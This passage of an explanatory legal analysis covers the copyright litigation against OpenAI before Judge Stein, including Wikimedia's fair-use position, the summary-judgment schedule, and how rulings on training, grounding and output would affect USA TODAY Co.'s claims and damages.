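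The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Wikimedia depends on free reuse of its articles but also needs people to visit its site. When OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings on 30 October, it left out Wikimedia's, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

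### When Stein may rule

In November Stein gave the publishers until 25 November to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on grounding and output. OpenAI's response would be due on 11 December and the publishers' reply on 18 December. Published accounts do not say whether the publishers filed the motion.

The parties had already extended the main schedule. In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) said a 2026 decision would be less likely if briefing ended on 6 November, and Stein later allowed two more weeks. OpenAI and Microsoft have also asked for a hearing. A ruling in 2027 therefore looks more likely. Trials would follow on anything Stein leaves undecided.

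### What each outcome would mean for USA TODAY Co.

A ruling would decide the claims of the parties to these motions. USA TODAY Co. is not one of them, so Stein's reasoning would be persuasive in its case but not formally binding.

GPT-5.6, which is not among the MDL's main models, may also fall outside the ruling. The publishers originally requested conversations only up to November 2024, and low rates of copying in older versions of ChatGPT are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 uses a news site today.

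**If the court rules that training is fair use**, USA TODAY Co.'s WebText evidence would probably lose most of its value, and its CMI claim would be much weaker. Its remaining case would rest mainly on the GPT-5.6 answers, and $250 million would be much harder to reach.

USA TODAY Co. could still argue that its situation differs from the Times's. If Stein relied on the Times's growing revenue, the company could point to its own falling revenue, though it would have to connect the fall to ChatGPT. It could also challenge how OpenAI collected the articles, because Alsup treated collecting books and training on them as separate uses.

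A ruling that **training is not fair use** would greatly strengthen USA TODAY Co.'s position in settlement talks. The company would still have to prove that it sued in time, that it owned and registered its articles, and which of them OpenAI copied. OpenAI would have a strong reason to appeal. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, separate awards for 6.3 million articles would exceed $4.7 billion, although OpenAI disputes the ownership or registration of millions of the publishers' works.

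**Training is fair use, but grounding or output is not.** This ruling would be close to Wikimedia's position, and the Second Circuit also judged Google's different uses of books separately. The GPT-5.6 answers would become the centre of USA TODAY Co.'s case, and its licences with Microsoft and Perplexity would support it. Its damages would depend on how many articles it could prove ChatGPT had fetched or reproduced, and it would need OpenAI's recent records to prove that. It would also find it harder to get a court to order the models destroyed, because OpenAI could stop fetching the newspapers' pages without retraining them.
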